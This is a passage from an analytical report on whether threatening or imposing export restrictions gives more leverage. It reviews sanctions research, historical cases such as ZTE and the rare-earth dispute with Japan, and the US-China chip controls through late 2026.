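These replies defend the model partly by making it harder to test, since they allow either result. The evidence on reputation defends it better. If targets respond to how a sender treated others, they must be paying some attention to what it will do next. But a record of enforcement would also matter under Morgan and Kobayashi's account, because firms and governments would use it to judge whether the law will have any force.

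The disagreement matters most for a government that has already imposed a ban. Under the bargaining view, continuing losses can still push the target towards a deal after a year or two, while under the adjustment view most of the leverage disappears within months.

### How a US chip threat against China compares

These results can indicate whether each factor makes a US threat to cut off China's frontier chips more or less likely to succeed. They can't be combined into a probability of success because the estimates come from different samples and use different definitions of success, and none of the studies covers a dispute after 2005.

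The cost that chip restrictions would impose on China gives Washington an advantage. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) links a country's power over another to an imbalance in how much each depends on the other's imports, and few sellers outside US control can offer comparable chips. This advantage is smaller because a chip ban would fall mainly on one industry, while TIES coders rated harm to the whole economy. China also supplies goods that American firms need, so retaliation could make the dependence less one-sided. A high cost would strengthen a ban as much as a threat, so it isn't a reason to prefer either.

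A lack of clarity has mostly weakened American threats, because Washington has often restricted chips without asking for anything in return. Clarity is also the factor US officials could change most easily. A demand to resume shipments of a named mineral by a given date would be clear, and both sides could check whether China had met it. A demand that China stop using AI to strengthen its military would be much harder to specify or verify. Combining either demand with complaints about trade and human rights would probably weaken the threat.

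Whether the security stakes make the threat less likely to succeed depends on what Washington demands. The studies classify disputes by what the sender wants, not by the goods it threatens to withhold. If Washington demanded limits on China's military programmes or its conduct towards Taiwan, the dispute would fall into a group where threats succeeded about half as often as in the group that includes demands for lower trade barriers. Beijing may see even a trade demand as a security matter if refusing means losing access to AI chips.

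Diplomatic distance weakens the case for threatening instead of imposing. The United States and China have no alliance, so they are at least two steps apart in the alliance network, where imposed sanctions did about as well as threats or better. In Kleinberg's results, friendlier past relations also made outright concessions more likely but had no visible effect on negotiated settlements. Washington might therefore have a better chance of a bargain in which it also gives something up than of an outright concession. American democracy favors threats, but only if voters would punish a president who promised to cut off chip sales and then didn't, and many of the firms and investors involved would welcome that retreat.

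The United States has not always carried out its threats. After the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, American politicians threatened to withdraw China's normal trade status unless it improved its human rights record. China refused, and the United States renewed the status every year. A U.S. business group had estimated that ending it could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. In 1994 President Clinton stopped making renewal conditional on human rights, and Congress made the status permanent in 2000. Kleinberg opens her study with this case to show how a government can weaken its own future threats.

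The chip controls since 2022 show that Washington will now accept large losses for its own companies. They are weaker evidence of whether it carries out threats, because it imposed many of them without first making a demand that China could have met. Washington later relaxed some of the restrictions. If it did so in return for a concession, that could help Beijing trust the next American promise, but if Beijing believes that Washington gave way to pressure from China or from American chipmakers, the next threat would be easier to resist.

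## What earlier export restrictions did to the supplier's position

Sanctions datasets record whether a target conceded, but not what happened to the supplier's sales afterwards. Those sales affect leverage because a target that buys less from the supplier has less to lose from the next cut-off. Trade statistics and a few past export restrictions give some idea of how quickly a supplier loses its position, and whether it loses more by threatening restrictions or by imposing them.

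### Trade under a threat and under sanctions

Economists usually estimate these effects with a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. They then check whether trade departs from the prediction during a dispute. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) applied such a model to the years 1960 to 2009 and found that trade between sender and target fell when the sender imposed sanctions but rose when it only threatened them. The pattern was the same for food and medicine. Afesorgbor suggests that firms on both sides stockpile before a restriction can take effect.

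Allen's doctoral thesis, *WINNING THE WAR* (2019), found a similar pattern. It combined data on threats and sanctions from TIES with data on trade between 180 countries from 1950 to 2005, excluding disputes about trade itself. An exporting country's sales to a customer rose by 43% when it threatened that customer with sanctions, but showed no clear change when it imposed them. The second result is less surprising given that the thesis counts every kind of sanction, including aid cuts and travel bans that don't restrict exports.

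The 43% is also a poor guide to chips. When Allen split the threats by severity, only threats of an embargo or blockade clearly raised the exporter's sales. A chip ban would belong with partial embargoes and ordinary trade restrictions, and threats of those had an estimated effect of about 28%, which could easily be due to chance.

Targets turn to other suppliers at the same time. Allen found that a target's purchases from its ten largest suppliers outside the dispute rose by a little over 42% during a threat and by 55% under sanctions. Once he allowed for this, his estimate of the rise in the threatening country's sales fell to about 26%.

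Suppose country B buys 60% of its imports from A and the rest from suppliers of that kind. On Allen's estimates, A's share would fall to about 57% under a threat and about 44% under sanctions. The 44% figure assumes that A's sales fall by 19%, an estimate too imprecise to rely on. Still, the example shows how A's sales can grow under a threat while its share shrinks.

Extra sales during a threat don't give A more leverage either. If B normally buys 100,000 chips a year and buys 143,000 because it fears a ban, it has about five months' supply stockpiled when the ban begins. A's firms have earned more, but the ban does B little harm for those five months.

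Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade*, report that trade falls before sanctions start. They used a database of only those sanctions that governments imposed, whereas Afesorgbor and Allen also had data on threats that were never carried out. Relations may already have been worse in the disputes that ended in sanctions, which could explain part of the disagreement.

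The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine are the best-documented example of a threat that reduced trade. Western governments imposed most of their export bans in the first two months and promised more if the war went on. In *Threat of Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) matched Russian customs records to the bans product by product. Shipments of products that governments banned after April 2022 had begun to fall many months before the bans. Shipments of products that one country had banned and others still allowed had also begun to fall.

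By one estimate, the escalation after April 2022 had reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion, or about six weeks' worth, by the end of 2023. Two-thirds of the loss came from goods that the supplying country never banned. Each of these trade flows shrank less than the banned ones, but there were many more of them.

A threat probably raises trade if buyers react first and lowers it if sellers do. Buyers who expect a ban want to stock up, while sellers may prefer to leave a market they expect to lose, particularly during a war. A threat to restrict chips could have either effect. If sellers withdraw early, the country making the threat loses customers without imposing any restrictions, and the target starts looking for substitutes as it would under a ban.

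### Trade after sanctions end

A supplier can win back its customers if the restriction is short. Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, estimate that complete trade sanctions cut trade between sender and target by 58%. Once sanctions were lifted, trade rose above its earlier level if they had lasted six years or less, but showed little sign of recovering if they had lasted longer.

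Dai and colleagues found that trade stayed depressed for about eight years after sanctions ended. Kwon and colleagues show that the older statistical method behind such estimates can give biased results when governments both impose and lift sanctions, so their study is the better guide. But neither study assigned durations at random. A government that keeps sanctions for a decade usually has a more serious dispute with the target, which would reduce trade anyway.

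Sanctions usually do only small and brief damage to the sender's whole economy, according to the review by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*. Senders tend to be larger than their targets and can choose measures that cost them little. The same review describes how targets adapt, as when sanctions on Iran raised its output in some branches of farming by up to 30%. But a national average can hide a heavy loss for one industry, and with chips most of the leverage comes from one industry.

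### Five restrictions compared

Individual cases allow a closer look at the restricted goods. The table briefly answers the same four questions about each of five export restrictions.

| Restriction | Threat beforehand? | Demand? | Concession | Supplier's share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US soybeans, 1973 | General warning | None | None | Over 90% of Japan's imports around 1980; about a third of world exports today |
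| US satellites, 1999 | None to China | None | None | From over 60% of world manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s to about 40% in 2007 |
| Chinese rare earths to Japan, 2010 | Vague warning | Release a detained captain | Captain released | From 80–90% of Japan's imports to at most about 70% by 2014 |
| US supplies to ZTE, 2018 | Suspended seven-year ban | Obey US export law and an earlier settlement | $1 billion, new board, outside monitors | ZTE resumed buying; no reliable figure |
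| Japanese chemicals to South Korea, 2019 | Vague warning | None officially | Compensation plan in 2023, cause disputed | From 42% to 8% of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports, 2018–2022 |

All five cases are famous because a government did restrict exports. A threat that worked quietly would not have become a famous case, so these five can't show whether threatening restrictions works better than imposing them. It is also unknown what the suppliers' market shares would have been without the restrictions. The cases are more useful for testing broad claims, such as that a cut-off always drives customers away permanently, and for seeing which goods customers managed to replace.

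### Soybeans and satellites

In June 1973, with food prices rising fast, President Nixon said he would seek new powers to control food exports. Two weeks later his administration stopped exports of soybeans. It soon replaced the embargo with licences that let exporters ship half of what they had contracted to sell, and it ended the controls that autumn. The administration wanted cheaper food at home and made no demands of Japan, which bought about nine-tenths of its soybeans from the United States.

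Brazil eventually overtook the United States as the largest soybean exporter, but its harvest had already more than tripled between 1970 and the spring of 1973, before the embargo. People often attribute Brazil's rise to the embargo, saying the cut-off shocked Japan into paying for soybean farming in the Brazilian savannah. Japan did finance such a programme, but it began only in 1979 and had opened up roughly 350,000 hectares by 2001, when Brazil was growing soybeans on about 14 million. The programme may have mattered more as a demonstration than those figures suggest.

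After the United States cut off soybean exports for a few months, Japan, its main customer, kept buying almost all its soybeans from American farmers for years. The embargo probably helped Brazil somewhat, but high prices and new varieties suited to the tropics would have drawn Brazilian farmers into the market anyway.

The satellite rules lasted much longer. After American companies helped investigate failed Chinese launches of their satellites, Congress feared that China was gaining knowledge useful for missiles. From March 1999, Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons. It did this to deny China the knowledge, and it made no demand that China could meet to have the rules lifted.

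The rules also applied to sales to allies and to foreign satellites containing American parts, so a European manufacturer that bought one American component could need State Department permission to sell the finished satellite. A Franco-Italian company, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites supposedly free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

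The American industry blamed the rules for its falling share of the market. It very likely lost some sales because of them, but the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also cut orders, and European firms were becoming stronger competitors. Customers order only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can change market shares considerably. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the rules from these other factors.

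American investigators also found that some of the substitute satellites, which Thales Alenia marketed as unrestricted, contained controlled US parts. By 2013 the company had stopped offering the line. Congress allowed the government to relax the rules for most countries that year but kept the ban on exports to China. By then the rules had held back China, the intended target, for more than a decade, but much of the lost business was with customers Congress never meant to punish.

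### Rare earths and Japan

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China produced more than 90% of the world's supply in 2010, when Japan's coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the disputed Senkaku Islands. According to Ifri, a French research institute, Premier Wen Jiabao threatened "unspecified action" unless Japan released the captain. On 21 September, two weeks after the arrest, Japanese companies began reporting that Chinese ports were holding back their rare earth shipments. Japan released the captain within days.

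China has always denied imposing an embargo, and some scholars also doubt that it did. Beijing had cut its export quotas sharply in July for all customers, and Japanese customs data show no obvious collapse in trade. Wang, Cook and Teixeira argue in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that monthly totals are too coarse to settle the matter, because they combine cheap metals with scarce ones and a price rise can hide a fall in volume. Traders also said at the time that Chinese producers with unused quota had stopped exporting.

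*Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) describes a Japanese government survey in which all 31 responding firms that traded in rare earths reported trouble importing them. Some said customs had refused their licences, and others said officials had stopped the goods in the customs area. The disruption was almost certainly real and aimed at Japan, although it was never a declared or complete ban.

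It is much less clear that the disruption freed the captain. China had also broken off ministerial exchanges, detained four Japanese citizens and discouraged tourism, and the release came only days after the first blocked shipments. Japan conceded nothing in the larger dispute over who owns the islands. In 2012 the Japanese government bought some of them from a private owner, and this time China did not stop the shipments, as Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) noted.

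Japan then reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths. Ifri (2012) calculated that China directly supplied 82% of Japan's imports of them in 2010 and that the share fell afterwards. Vekasi measured the change with an index that is 0 when one country supplies everything and approaches 1 as purchases spread across more countries. Japan's score rose from about 0.2 before 2010 to about 0.6 in 2014, so its largest supplier had at most about 70% of the trade by then. The American score also rose, but then fell back to about 0.4.

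Vekasi argues that political pressure explains the difference, since both countries faced the same Chinese quotas and prices but only Japan had been coerced. Her statistical model also suggests that quotas and prices can't fully account for Japan's response. But one of the two sharp rises in the Japanese index came in February 2009, well before the arrest. Japan had also prioritized research into using less of the metals since about 2007 or 2008, so the cut-off accelerated an existing policy.

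In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) cites this case to argue that China uses up its rare-earth leverage by exercising it, while each new generation of chips renews American leverage. The claim about China fits Japan better than the rest of the world. Fifteen years later, in 2025, China still dominated rare-earth refining and could use export controls on the same metals against Washington. A supplier can lose leverage over the customer it coerced but keep it over customers that felt no need to prepare.

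### Chipmaking chemicals and South Korea

In 2019 Japan was the supplier in a dispute with South Korea. South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the colonial period. That March, Japan's finance minister raised the possibility of retaliation but did not mention chemicals. In July Japan began to require a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials used in making chips and displays.

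Officially, Japan was correcting weak Korean controls on sensitive goods and had no demand. Few in Seoul believed that, and the South Korean government complained to the World Trade Organization and nearly ended an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan. The court rulings stood. In March 2023 a new South Korean president, who wanted closer ties with Japan for his own reasons, proposed that a Korean foundation pay the victims, and Japan lifted the controls on the three chemicals that month. Nearly three years of pressure had produced nothing under his predecessor, so a bargain is less likely than the timing suggests.

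Japan's restriction on exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea was mild. Japan approved the first licence within about five weeks, and Korean chip factories kept running. Even so, Japan's share of South Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning chips, fell from about 42% in 2018 to 8% in 2022. Its share of imports of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, fell less, from 93% to 77%.

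Korean firms could make or buy sufficiently pure hydrogen fluoride fairly soon, but making the best photoresists required skills that few companies outside Japan had. Import shares also overstate how much business Japanese companies lost, because some of them supplied Korean customers from plants in Belgium or South Korea. The Japanese government has less control over those sales, so its leverage may have fallen more than its companies' sales did.

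### The ban on ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, relied on American chips and software. The US government found that ZTE had been shipping equipment containing American parts to Iran, and in March 2016 BIS put the company on the Entity List. Within weeks, BIS gave ZTE a temporary licence to keep buying, then renewed it several times while the two sides negotiated. In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and pay $892 million.

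Accounts of the later ban often leave out this first settlement, which ZTE made while it could still buy American parts. BIS had formally imposed the restriction but was using it as a threat, and it kept postponing the deadline as long as ZTE cooperated.

The settlement included a second threat, a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE that BIS suspended on condition that the company kept its promises. One promise was to discipline employees involved in the Iranian sales. ZTE told officials that it had done so, but it had paid most of them their full bonuses. On 15 April 2018 BIS put the ban into force.

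This threat failed even though its terms were clear and the potential harm was enormous. ZTE may have expected nobody to check, or thought that Washington would not wreck a large company over bonuses. In the bargaining model described earlier, a weak target sometimes refuses in the hope that the sender will back down, and ZTE's false reports were a hidden form of that refusal.

The ban worked quickly. By 9 May ZTE had stopped its main operations, and on 7 June the Commerce Department announced a new settlement. ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept BIS-chosen monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) that year.

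ZTE conceded more under the ban than it had under the first threat, contrary to the expectation that leverage falls once a target has suffered the initial damage. The reason seems to be that most of the damage was still to come. ZTE had no other source for many of its parts, and a few more months without them could have destroyed it. It was also able to meet the demands, BIS could check that it had, and ZTE had good reason to expect relief if it complied.

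Very little of this applies to a dispute with the Chinese government. A state can support its companies through years of losses, and it won't go bankrupt because it lacks one product. Beijing itself made no clearly identifiable concession. President Trump said in May that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and he tied this to trade talks. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, was then waiting for Chinese approval to buy the Dutch company NXP. Beijing never approved the deal, and Qualcomm abandoned it in July, two weeks after BIS lifted the ban.

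Trump's intervention may also have weakened later threats, since it suggested that a Chinese leader could bypass the officials enforcing the law by appealing to the president. But the Senate voted in June to restore the ban. Although Congress dropped the measure from the final bill, the vote showed that relief granted by a president might not last.

The second settlement also included a suspended ten-year ban, which BIS can activate if ZTE breaks the terms. ZTE now knows that BIS will act, so this threat should be more credible than the one it ignored in 2017. But it covers only ZTE's conduct and gives Washington no direct leverage over Chinese policy.

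China's drive to make its own chips began before the ZTE ban, though many accounts credit the ban with starting it. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund of about $20 billion in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the next year, set targets for replacing foreign components. The ban probably changed the attitude of Chinese companies, which had preferred American parts because they were better and had treated self-reliance as the government's concern. After watching ZTE shut down in under four weeks, they had a commercial reason to look for other suppliers.

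It is impossible to say how much of the later substitution came from the ban, because the United States put far broader restrictions on Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, in May 2019. China's total spending on imported chips grew by more than a third between 2018 and 2021. Higher prices and stockpiling explain some of that growth, but the new interest in domestic suppliers did not reduce China's spending on foreign chips in those three years.

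## The US chip controls as a series of threats and impositions

The US government told ZTE in advance what it had to do to avoid a ban, imposed the ban when the company broke those terms, and lifted it once ZTE paid. By contrast, it imposed most of its chip controls on China without a threat or a demand, and only later began offering to ease some of them in exchange for concessions. China has responded sometimes by cutting off exports of its own metals and sometimes by threatening to.

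Both governments have eased restrictions since 2025, but it is often unclear whether one did so because of the other. Below, an exchange counts as documented if officials or a published agreement linked the two sides' steps, and as inferred if only the timing links them. Even official statements need some caution, because a minister may describe giving way under pressure as a change of policy, or a retreat that gained little as a clever trade.

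### Rules without a demand, 2022–2024

BIS imposed the October 2022 rule without first offering China a way to avoid it by changing a policy. The letter it sent Nvidia in late August was itself a restriction, requiring licences for the company's best chips. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, again without demanding a policy change. According to CSIS, American officials justified the first rule by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. They never offered to drop the rule if China stopped any of these uses.

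These three rounds therefore produced no concessions, but they weren't failed attempts at coercion either. According to CSIS, however, Beijing regarded the controls from the start as economic coercion meant to hold back China's technology.

China's early responses also came without demands. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and announced similar rules for graphite three days after BIS published the October 2023 rule. Chinese officials cited national security for these export rules, so only the timing suggests they were retaliation.

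The connection is much clearer for China's minerals ban of December 2024. One day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing stopped exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the widening chip curbs and puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99%. The ban won no concessions at first, and BIS issued two more sets of chip rules the next month.

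### Rare earths, the H20 and design software

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced very high tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China responded by requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country, and shipments slowed at once. Beijing published no list of demands, but it was widely understood to want the tariffs removed.

On 9 April, as American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 125%, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is a reason to deny China the chips. BIS had made no public threat beforehand and asked China for nothing.

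The US and Chinese governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days. The next day BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American law. CSIS says China then stopped all rare earth exports. Car factories in several countries were soon short of rare earth magnets.

Washington looked for something to withhold in return. It used "is informed" letters to restrict chip-design software and ethane, which is a raw material for plastics and has no obvious military importance. It also suspended licences it had already granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes these steps as a search for leverage to make China release the minerals. The letters contained no such demand, but American officials were complaining publicly about the missing rare earths, so Beijing could easily tell what would end the restrictions.

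In June, after talks in London, China committed to issuing rare earth licences, and the United States committed in return to lifting its new controls. BIS withdrew the software restriction in early July, about five weeks after imposing it.

It is less clear whether the H20 was part of the bargain. CSIS includes licensed H20 sales in the June agreement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate immediately after the London talks that there was "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". On 14 July, however, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then suggested that the H20 decision was a concession in return for magnets. Other officials claimed that the ban had always been a bargaining chip, though Rhodium Group notes that they had never said so before.

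The claim about the ban's original purpose is doubtful, given the reason Washington gave Nvidia in April. Washington probably imposed the ban to deny China the chips and later used it to bargain for magnets. Lobbying also mattered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump four days before the announcement, and the company had long argued that the ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

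In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips they could now sell in China. The American companies would pay this, so it wasn't a concession by Beijing. But the deal gave Washington a financial reason to keep the sales going, which could have made its promise of access more believable. It could also have suggested to Beijing that the security case for the ban was weak.

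At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. China's 2024 energy-efficiency rules also technically barred H20 installations, though Rhodium Group did not say that anyone was enforcing them. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

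A government that discourages its companies from buying a chip presumably won't give up much to keep it available. Some of this reluctance may have been feigned, since a country that wants better chips has reason to look uninterested in mediocre ones. Lutnick had also made buying them politically awkward by saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Rhodium Group divides US controls into *foundational* ones, meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries, and *transactional* ones, meant for bargaining. It classes limits on chipmaking machines as foundational and limits on design software as transactional. The H20 restriction moved from one group to the other in three months, which makes it harder for Beijing to tell which other controls are open to negotiation.

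The new policy also gave Beijing a reason to keep supporting Huawei. Trump's officials were considering what Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale", under which Washington would allow sales of better chips as Chinese ones improved. Each advance by a Chinese chipmaker would then bring access to better American chips too, so the United States would be rewarding the substitution that reduces its leverage.

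### The affiliates rule and the truce

At the end of September 2025, BIS extended its controls to firms at least half owned by companies on the Entity List. Rhodium Group had reported in July that such a rule was pending, so companies had some warning, but Washington attached no demand to the rule. Chinese officials complained that it came only two weeks after another round of trade talks.

China responded on 9 October with a much broader measure, announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This copied the American rule that covers chips made abroad. The widest provisions were not due to take effect until 1 December, so they were a threat for almost eight weeks. On 10 October, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on all critical software, both from 1 November.

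Neither government carried out its main threat. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a one-year truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, which had been in force for about six weeks, and China suspended its October controls.

The agreement covered much more than these two rules. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) lists lower American tariffs in exchange for Chinese action on the ingredients of fentanyl, renewed soybean purchases and the pause in rare earth controls. China also suspended its December 2024 minerals ban. It kept the April licensing system for rare earths but promised to make licences easier to get. The whole exchange is documented, but there is no way to tell how much China gave up specifically to end the affiliates rule.

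The truce also had an unwritten part. CSIS reports that the United States had at least implicitly promised in June to hold back new export controls, and that after Busan it effectively paused all new controls that might affect China. If CSIS is right, Beijing's most valuable gain may have been avoiding new restrictions, though this is an inference. The pause was also incomplete, since the Commerce Department reportedly told toolmakers in April 2026 to stop supplying two Hua Hong chip plants.

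Suspending the affiliates rule may also have weakened the effort to deny China chips. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, relays a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but did not list Aivres, which exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The newspaper found that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. The case shows how much hardware can pass through an unlisted subsidiary, although many of the exports predate the affiliates rule and it isn't clear that the rule would have stopped an exporter based in the United States.

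### The H200 and Beijing's reluctance to buy

In December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lifting the H20 ban had undone a recent control, but the H200 is more powerful than the A100, which BIS had restricted in 2022, so Washington was now easing the original controls too.

China announced no concession in return, and two accounts of the deal disagree about who made it. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), refers to a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that Trump and Huang brokered the deal, and that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

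*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Ya Libnan's longer version of the Reuters story, says the change followed months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia wanted sales, the Treasury would get revenue, and Trump's advisers hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Those reasons are enough to explain the decision without a secret Chinese promise. Beijing's power over rare earths may also have helped by giving Trump a reason to protect the truce, but no published document ties the minerals to the H200.

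Beijing was again slow to accept the offer. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep the H200 out, and later that month that the government had approved some purchases with conditions. Beijing apparently wanted the chips for training advanced models but also wanted its companies to keep buying from domestic suppliers. Controlling purchases also gave it a way to bargain, since the United States gets no revenue from chips that China refuses to import, and China does not come to depend on them.

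Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not say whether the halt was permanent or give a reason for it, so it would be wrong to code it as a new American ban or a Chinese boycott.

The interruption may matter more to Chinese buyers than the reason for it. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese government trade institute, as saying that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in promoting Chinese chips, but the history of the H20 partly supports his complaint. A company that expects another reversal will value an American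 licence less and keep adapting its software to Huawei's processors.

The permitted sales may also have reduced the immediate harm of another ban. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the same newspaper that Chinese companies could run their current services on the H20s and H200s they already had for another six to 12 months. Training the next generation of models would be harder because it needs thousands of well-connected chips running for months.

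American suppliers can lose customers even while licences remain available. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 54% reported losing business because of licensing delays. A third had waited more than 300 days for a decision. A licence requirement that officials mean to hold in reserve can therefore have some of the effects of a ban.

### The data-centre rule

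In November 2026 Washington imposed another chip control without making a demand. BIS released its rule on overseas data centres just before Trump flew to Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day he and Xi held their talks. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting computing abroad, and asked nothing of the Chinese government.

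The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get almost a third of its advanced computing from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, The Straits Times reports. How much of that computing China loses will depend on enforcement.

Morrison Foerster says law firms had expected some parts of the rule but were surprised by others. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they may "face future export restrictions". For them the rule is partly a threat until mid-February 2027. BIS is also taking comments until 19 January, so it could soften the terms before then. Trump could trade softer terms for something from Beijing, but his officials haven't publicly offered to do so.

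Domestic politics is a more likely reason for the timing than the summit. Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections, which encouraged officials who wanted tighter controls. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency's own regulation.

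China first responded publicly on 17 November, when its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry gave no deadline and didn't say what it would restrict. Its response was still stronger than in June, when it protested against an earlier American attempt to close loopholes but didn't threaten anything, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

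China's Foreign Ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Under the definitions used here, the rule is denial rather than coercion, because Washington named nothing China could do to have it withdrawn.

The Shenzhen meetings were friendly but produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI and were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

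Beijing then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. It could have let its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban end on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January 2027, which is 17 days after the wider truce expires. That would let Beijing see what Washington does about the truce before deciding on the minerals. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

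Around the same time, a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets, and Trump had been lobbying for Huang's return to Nvidia. The Straits Times found no evidence that the events were connected, although their timing could suggest a bargain. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told the newspaper that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's comeback but may have announced it early to send Trump a message.

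Chinese scholars describe the extension as a pause in retaliation. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" if the next American chip measure goes further. This is the clearest current example of a threat held in reserve, because mineral exports continue and both governments know that Beijing could stop them.

The divisions in Washington make it harder to judge how Beijing will respond to American threats. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on splits within the administration and see Trump as Xi's best option. Beijing has less reason to concede to a threat of new controls if it expects Trump to overrule the officials who want them, and less reason to trust a promise of access if it doubts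 that he can restrain those officials.

Suppose those doubts reduce credibility in the earlier leverage formula from 0.7 to 0.6 and assurance from 0.8 to 0.5. Leverage then falls from 50% to 10% of the harm a cut-off would do. The numbers are invented, but they show how a divided government could lose most of its bargaining power even if it could still do just as much harm.

Congress may soon ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them would bar sales of these chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Such a law would make continued denial very credible, but it would also stop the president from trading the chips for anything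 until the ban ended, unless Congress let him waive it.

Investigators are also asking how well the existing rules worked. Bessent wanted Nvidia to explain who had overseen compliance, and Senator John Kennedy called for Lutnick to testify about enforcement. If banned chips were reaching China in large numbers, Beijing already knows that a ban hurts less than its terms suggest. Stricter enforcement could therefore restore some leverage without a new restriction.

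### What worked as a threat and what worked as a ban

The table codes each measure using the same questions, as of early December 2026. A threat counted only if it gave the other side time to act before the restriction took effect, and a demand could be informal if officials had made it obvious.

| Measure | Threat first? | Demand? | Imposed? | What the other side gave | Evidence of an exchange |
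|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules, 2022–2024 | No | No | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Chinese minerals ban, December 2024 | No | No | Yes | Nothing at first; later part of the truce | Inferred |
| Chinese rare earth licences, April 2025 | No | Informal: lower tariffs | Yes | US lifted its May curbs, possibly also the H20 ban | Documented for the May curbs, disputed for the H20 |
| US H20 ban, April 2025 | No | No | Yes | Possibly some rare earth licences | Disputed |
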